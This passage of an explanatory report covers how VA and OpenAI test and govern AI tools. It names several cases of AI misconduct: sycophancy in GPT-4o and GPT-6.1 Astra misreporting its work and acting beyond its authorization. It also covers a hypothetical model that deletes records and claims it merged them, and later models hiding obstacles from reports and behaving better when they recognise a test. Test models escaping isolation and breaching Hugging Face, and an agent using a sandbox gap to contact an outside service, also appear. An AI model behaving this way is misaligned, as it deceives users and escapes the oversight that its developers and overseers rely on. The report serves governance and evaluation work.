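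Meanwhile, VA is expanding its medical AI scribe, the tool it does treat as high-impact. Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reported in September that VA wanted a department-wide contract this year. Eight days later, Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*, reported that the company Abridge had won a place on one.

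### Why generated text is harder to monitor

A clinical note, unlike a sepsis score, can't be checked against a single right answer. Two good doctors could write very different notes on the same consultation. If a patient mentions missing a week of blood pressure tablets, one doctor may leave this out as trivial and another may include it because the patient's blood pressure was high. Reviewers therefore have to decide which facts matter before they can count omissions, and they won't always agree.

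The tools also change. When the inspectors did their review, neither chat tool could search the web, so the tools' knowledge was out of date. VA has since said that Copilot Chat can. This may correct some outdated answers, but it also lets unreliable web pages influence a clinical draft. A test done before the change would not have covered that risk. M-25-21 requires plans for reassessing high-impact AI after a "significant modification", which includes a major change to its purpose or software. VA didn't have to follow that rule for tools it had not classed as high-impact.

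Finally, staff keep finding new uses for chat tools. A sepsis model does one job, but anyone can give a chat tool a new task by writing a prompt. Error rates depend partly on the prompt, so the 56 shared prompts for clinical notes are best treated as 56 slightly different note-writing tools, and a committee that tests one learns little about the others.

### How to measure the errors

The inspectors cite a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues that measured errors in AI-written clinical notes. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences that language models had produced under 18 set-ups. They found hallucinations in 1.5% of the sentences and rated 44% of those as major, meaning that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Omissions were more common, at a rate of 3.5%, but only 17% of them were major.

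A rate of 1.5% sounds low, but a note has many sentences. For a note of 30 sentences, the expected number of major inventions is:

30 × 0.015 × 0.44 ≈ 0.2

That is about one for every five notes. The study measured drafts before a clinician had corrected them, and it did not test VA's tools or prompts. Newer models may also do better. The figures therefore can't serve as an estimate of VA's own rate, but they do give VA a reason to measure it.

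The most direct method is for clinicians to compare a random sample of notes with recordings or transcripts of the visits. At the study's rates, 100 notes would contain about 20 major fabrications, though the count would usually vary between 12 and 29 by chance. If the true rate doubled, the reviewers would probably notice. With only 20 notes, they would expect four but could easily find from one to eight, so they could miss a doubling. At ten minutes a note, reviewing 100 takes about 17 hours of clinicians' time.

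The reviewers should also check some notes that clinicians wrote themselves, ideally without knowing which notes are AI-generated. Clinicians also forget and misremember things, so the committee needs a comparison like the one Amsterdam made with its caseworkers.

**Checking statements against the record** is easier to automate. Software splits a note into separate claims, such as "takes 5 mg of warfarin", and looks for evidence of each in the transcript or the patient's chart. This can catch invented claims but not omissions. Finding omissions requires starting with the important facts in the source and looking for each in the note. The chart may also be wrong, and then a false statement will appear well supported.

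**A second model** can do this checking, or score whole notes for accuracy and completeness. It can cover every note but makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it examines 2,000 statements, of which 30 are invented, and it catches 90% of the invented ones but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Invented | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 99 | 126 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 1,871 | 1,874 |

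Only 21% of its flags are correct because what it is meant to detect is rare. Clinicians who had to review every flag might soon start to ignore them.

The second model could still be useful for tracking the overall error rate. If the committee knows how often the checker is wrong, it can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Here that is (6.3% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or about 1.5%. This estimate depends heavily on the checker's accuracy. If the checker's false positive rate is 4% instead of 5%, the same 6.3% flag rate would mean that 2.7% of the statements are invented. The committee therefore needs clinicians to review a sample of the second model's verdicts, and to repeat the review whenever either model changes. A checker built on the same model as the note-writer may also miss errors that the note-writer tends to make.

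**User reports** take few resources to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor measure of how common errors are. If VA staff had used the chat tools for 1,000 notes, the drafts would have contained about 200 major fabrications at the study's rates. The safety system contained no mention of AI. Clinicians may have corrected nearly all the errors, but a busy doctor who fixes a sentence has little reason to report it.

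If the software keeps both the draft and the signed note, the committee can measure what clinicians change without asking them to report anything. Fewer changes could mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them closely. To help determine which, the committee can give clinicians practice notes with known errors to edit and count how many errors they catch.

**Retesting at each version change** requires a fixed set of cases. A committee might keep 200 consultations, with a list of the facts that clinicians agreed each note must contain. It would run each consultation more than once through every new version of the model or prompt, because the same prompt can produce different text each time. At the study's rates, 200 notes would contain about 40 major inventions. An increase to 60 would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, and detecting a smaller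 increase would require more cases.

The vendor may not announce every update, so the committee should also rerun the set on a schedule. It should not share the cases with the vendor, since a model trained on them would do well on the test without necessarily writing better notes. M-25-21 encourages agencies to check for this problem when they buy AI.

The inspectors used Copilot Chat more carefully in their own review. They analyzed interview transcripts and documents using standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the originals. That is practical for one team with one task, but for thousands of clinicians, VA would probably have to start with a short list of approved prompts for common jobs, test those, and treat any other clinical use as a pilot.

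## OpenAI: deciding whether to release a model

A deployer such as VA can retest a chat tool when the model behind it changes, but the developer decides how the new version behaves and when users get it. In April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, then withdrew it within days. By contrast, in September 2026 it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did poorly in OpenAI's own tests. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when the GPT-4o update came out, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a bad release could affect far more people than a hospital committee's mistake.

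### Who can delay a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

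The executives who approve a launch also have commercial reasons to want it, a conflict of interest that US bank supervisors tried to keep out of model validation. The board committee's power to delay a launch is therefore important. But OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, so the committee may hear mostly what those leaders choose to report.

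The framework covers severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must also be in place during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard is very vague, since any safety rule would require reducing a risk sufficiently. The objection is fair, because the wording leaves the advisory group and the executives to decide case by case what is enough.

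OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that covers models under the EU's AI Act, uses legal thresholds that the older framework doesn't depend on. OpenAI was rewriting the older framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In July, OpenAI models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

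### Why the GPT-4o update flattered people

Before April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, most of which attracted little attention. The April update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened, though the account is OpenAI's own.

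In part of the training, the model writes responses, which are scored by several "reward signals", and it learns to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

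For example, suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model could answer honestly or flatter the user. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal, but flattery gets more user approval.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 8 | 5 |
| User approval | 5 | 9 |
| Combined, with approval at 15% of the weight | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Combined, with approval at 45% of the weight | 6.65 | 6.80 |

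A change that gives approval 15% of the weight is harmless here, because the honest answer still scores much higher than the flattering one. Three such changes together raise approval's weight to 45%, and the flattering answer then scores higher. A committee that approves each change separately could therefore approve a combination that fails, so it needs to test the finished model.

### What the tests showed before launch

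OpenAI did test the finished model, in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | generally good |
| Safety tests | mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | no failure mentioned |
| Trial with a small number of users | ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | users seemed to like it |
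| Hands-on testing by experts | how the model felt in practice | some thought its behaviour was slightly off |

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, discourages it, and staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

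OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' doubts alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The trial was poor evidence on this question because, like the care-needs score, it measured the wrong thing. People often enjoy flattery, so a flattering model tends to get good ratings, and a larger trial would only have made the misleading result more certain. OpenAI had also trained the model partly to please users, using thumbs ratings that were also one of the measures in the trial.

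A small trial can also miss rare harm. Suppose the update would lead one user in 10,000 to do something dangerous, such as stop taking a medicine. A trial with 10,000 users would include about one such person, who might well give the model a thumbs-up. Releasing the update to 500 million weekly users would affect about 50,000 people this way.

OpenAI presents the choice as launching the update or withholding it. A short delay to find out what was bothering the testers might have been better than either. Staff could, for instance, have given the old and new versions 200 descriptions of unwise plans and counted the approving replies from each. This would have let them measure what was only a vague worry, probably within days.

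### The withdrawal and the new rules

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. They began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

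OpenAI responded quickly and could do so for every user at once, whereas a hospital that withdraws a vendor's tool protects only its own patients. But the same central control had also spread the fault to everyone in two days. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people while the company watched for problems.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch.
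- It would block on rough measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who had agreed to give feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first two matter most. Until then, OpenAI had used tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and poor results had not directly blocked a launch. OpenAI did not explain how many testers must object, how strongly, or who settles a disagreement between them and the people who want to launch.

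OpenAI's promise to announce updates helps deployers. It did not announce the April change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it wrote too little about it in the release notes. An organisation whose staff used ChatGPT therefore had no good way to know that it should repeat its own tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its alignment tests

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over deception. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026) broke the story in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reporting that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

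The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. She said it also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization".

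Suppose a user asks the model to tidy up a company's customer database. The model finds 3,000 records that look like duplicates, deletes them without asking, and reports that it merged them. It has exceeded its permission and misreported what it did. Either fault is bad, but together they are much worse because the user has no reason to look for the missing records.

Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to the Associated Press article, the model had become more persistent, which helps it finish hard tasks but can also lead it to exceed what the user has authorised. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI had delayed the model, while CNN's *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release it.

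Stopping the launch over deception is consistent with the rules OpenAI adopted after GPT-4o, but it doesn't prove that those rules were the cause. The Hugging Face break-in had made misbehaving agents a public issue, and the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The 2026 decision was easier in one respect, because the tests had found the problem. In 2025, the measurements looked good and only the testers were uneasy. OpenAI has not publicly described a later case of that kind.

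### How large a regression is too large?

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety report, that both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. The safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a separate section on this called "Blocker Deception".

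OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest about its actions, then released two models that were less open about obstacles. These decisions may be consistent, since the later regression could have been smaller or less harmful, and GPT-6.1 Astra had also done worse on scope authorization. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the limit it missed.

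| | Public | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | the roles of the advisory group, leadership and board committee | whether the board committee took part in either decision |
| Tests | the main types, and many results for released models | the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Limits | two kinds of regression that helped to stop a model | how large a regression has to be |
| Safeguards | they must "sufficiently" reduce severe risks | what evidence is sufficient |

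Publishing test questions would remove much of their value, and publishing details of weak safeguards could help attackers. Neither reason for secrecy seems to apply to a pass mark, or to one overall score for a model that nobody outside the company will use.

Comparing a model only with its predecessor also lets small declines add up. If OpenAI allowed each version to be up to 10% worse than the last on some measure, the model could be 61% worse after five releases, even though every one had passed. A committee also needs a fixed reference, like the one in the *AEGIS* sepsis trial.

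The tests are becoming harder to trust. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 75% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate will be only 0.5%. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from a more test-aware model mean that the behaviour of OpenAI's models outside tests is getting worse. This is plausible, though a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

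OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges the problem and pairs fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. Simulations based on real work are probably the most useful of these for a release decision, because they should be harder for a model to tell apart from ordinary tasks.

### The November 2026 statement

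On 18 November 2026, the day after it published the GPT-6.2 safety report, OpenAI explained its wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, then to public release. Before each transition, a safety review evaluates both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese-language summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

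Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, it has to pass tests for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions. OpenAI also replays records of past Codex jobs to see how the new model would handle them. Staff then use the model, which has access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, while OpenAI monitors everything it does. This stage is a pilot with higher stakes than most, because a misbehaving model could damage the company's own systems.

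Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for dangerous misuse and for misbehaviour by the model. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

Monitoring is only useful if somebody acts on it quickly. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of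 an order to stop. This faster cutoff would have saved little time on 20 September unless the first person to look at the alert had the authority to give the order.

Outside evaluators could make the process more credible, and OpenAI has begun a pilot that brings some into the company. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised them "employee level" access, but the pilot appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators who see only what the company selects are in much the same position as the journalists who tested Amsterdam's model through city officials.

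### Measuring political bias in a general-purpose model

A bias audit of a hiring tool compares selection rates. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject and has no such rates, so the developer first has to decide what a biased answer would look like. OpenAI did this for political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025.

The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions of a question, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. On immigration, for example, one version might ask neutrally about the effects of a border policy, while others assumed that it was cruel or far too weak. Another language model then scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias, and looked for five faults:

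| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Personal political expression | presents a political opinion as its own |
| Asymmetric coverage | emphasises one side where several views are legitimate |
| User escalation | adopts and amplifies the user's political stance |
| User invalidation | dismisses the user's view beyond correcting facts |
| Political refusal | declines to answer without a good reason |

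User escalation resembles the fault in the GPT-4o update. A model can also escalate equally with liberals and conservatives, so a test that compared only the average treatment of each side might find no bias.

The models stayed close to neutral on neutral or mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly conservative ones did. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias.

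The 0.01% figure is low partly because it covers all responses, and most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one response in 100 is political, 0.01% of all responses is 1% of the political ones. If ChatGPT gave a billion responses a day, 100,000 of them would show signs of bias. The share of political responses with signs of bias would be a better measure.

OpenAI defined bias, wrote the questions, built the models and used one of its own models as the grader. The grader could share the slant of the models it scores. Publishing the method lets critics dispute the definition, but independent testing would also need fresh questions and human graders from across the political spectrum. The test started with US English, so a model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike may still handle Indian or Brazilian politics badly.

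Good results on political bias also don't show whether a model is biased by race or sex. An employer that wants to use a general-purpose model to summarise job applications still has to test it for that use. It could submit the same applications several times with only the names changed, and check whether the summaries become less favourable for some groups.

### A proposal for internal audit

OpenAI tests its models, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether its release process works, for instance whether testers' objections reach the people who decide. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers of the most advanced models set up internal audit to check this, as banks already do to check their model validation.

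The auditors would report directly to the board, so that executives could not suppress a finding. A chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. Auditors would examine four types of evidence: policies and organisation charts; internal reports and descriptions of safety controls; interviews, incident records and test results; and technical material such as logs, code and model evaluations. They could audit at three levels:

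| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | dangerous abilities, reliability of safeguards | fast | high | high |
| Surrounding systems | access, monitoring, incident response | moderately | medium | medium |
| Governance | who decides, release conditions, escalation | slowly | low | low |

The proposal has some regulatory backing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many of these developers have signed, requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks and to report the results to the board. The code doesn't specify whether an internal audit team or somebody else makes the assessment.

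The pace of model releases and the staff time audits take are serious objections to auditing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after roughly every third release, and its findings on a particular model could be out of date by the time they arrive. More frequent audits would take more time from the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. These are good arguments against auditing every model in depth, but much weaker ones against auditing governance, which changes slowly and takes less work to check.

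People who can judge a test for dangerous abilities are also scarce, and many already work for the developers. Yet finding the main gap in the GPT-4o process did not require that skill. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but no required test measured it. An auditor could have noticed this before the launch by comparing the list of rules with the list of tests.

The hardest problem is keeping auditors independent. Auditors employed by the company may be reluctant to criticise its founders, especially where a few people dominate the company. An outside firm would be more independent, but it would need access to valuable secrets and would still want its contract renewed. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, with an internal head of audit and outside specialists who see only the sensitive material their task requires.

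Auditors also can't stop a launch, so their reports need to reach someone who can. At OpenAI, that would be the Safety and Security Committee, which would then have a source of information besides briefings from company leaders. The auditors could sensibly start by examining the records of the GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra decisions to find out who objected, who decided, and what evidence they had.
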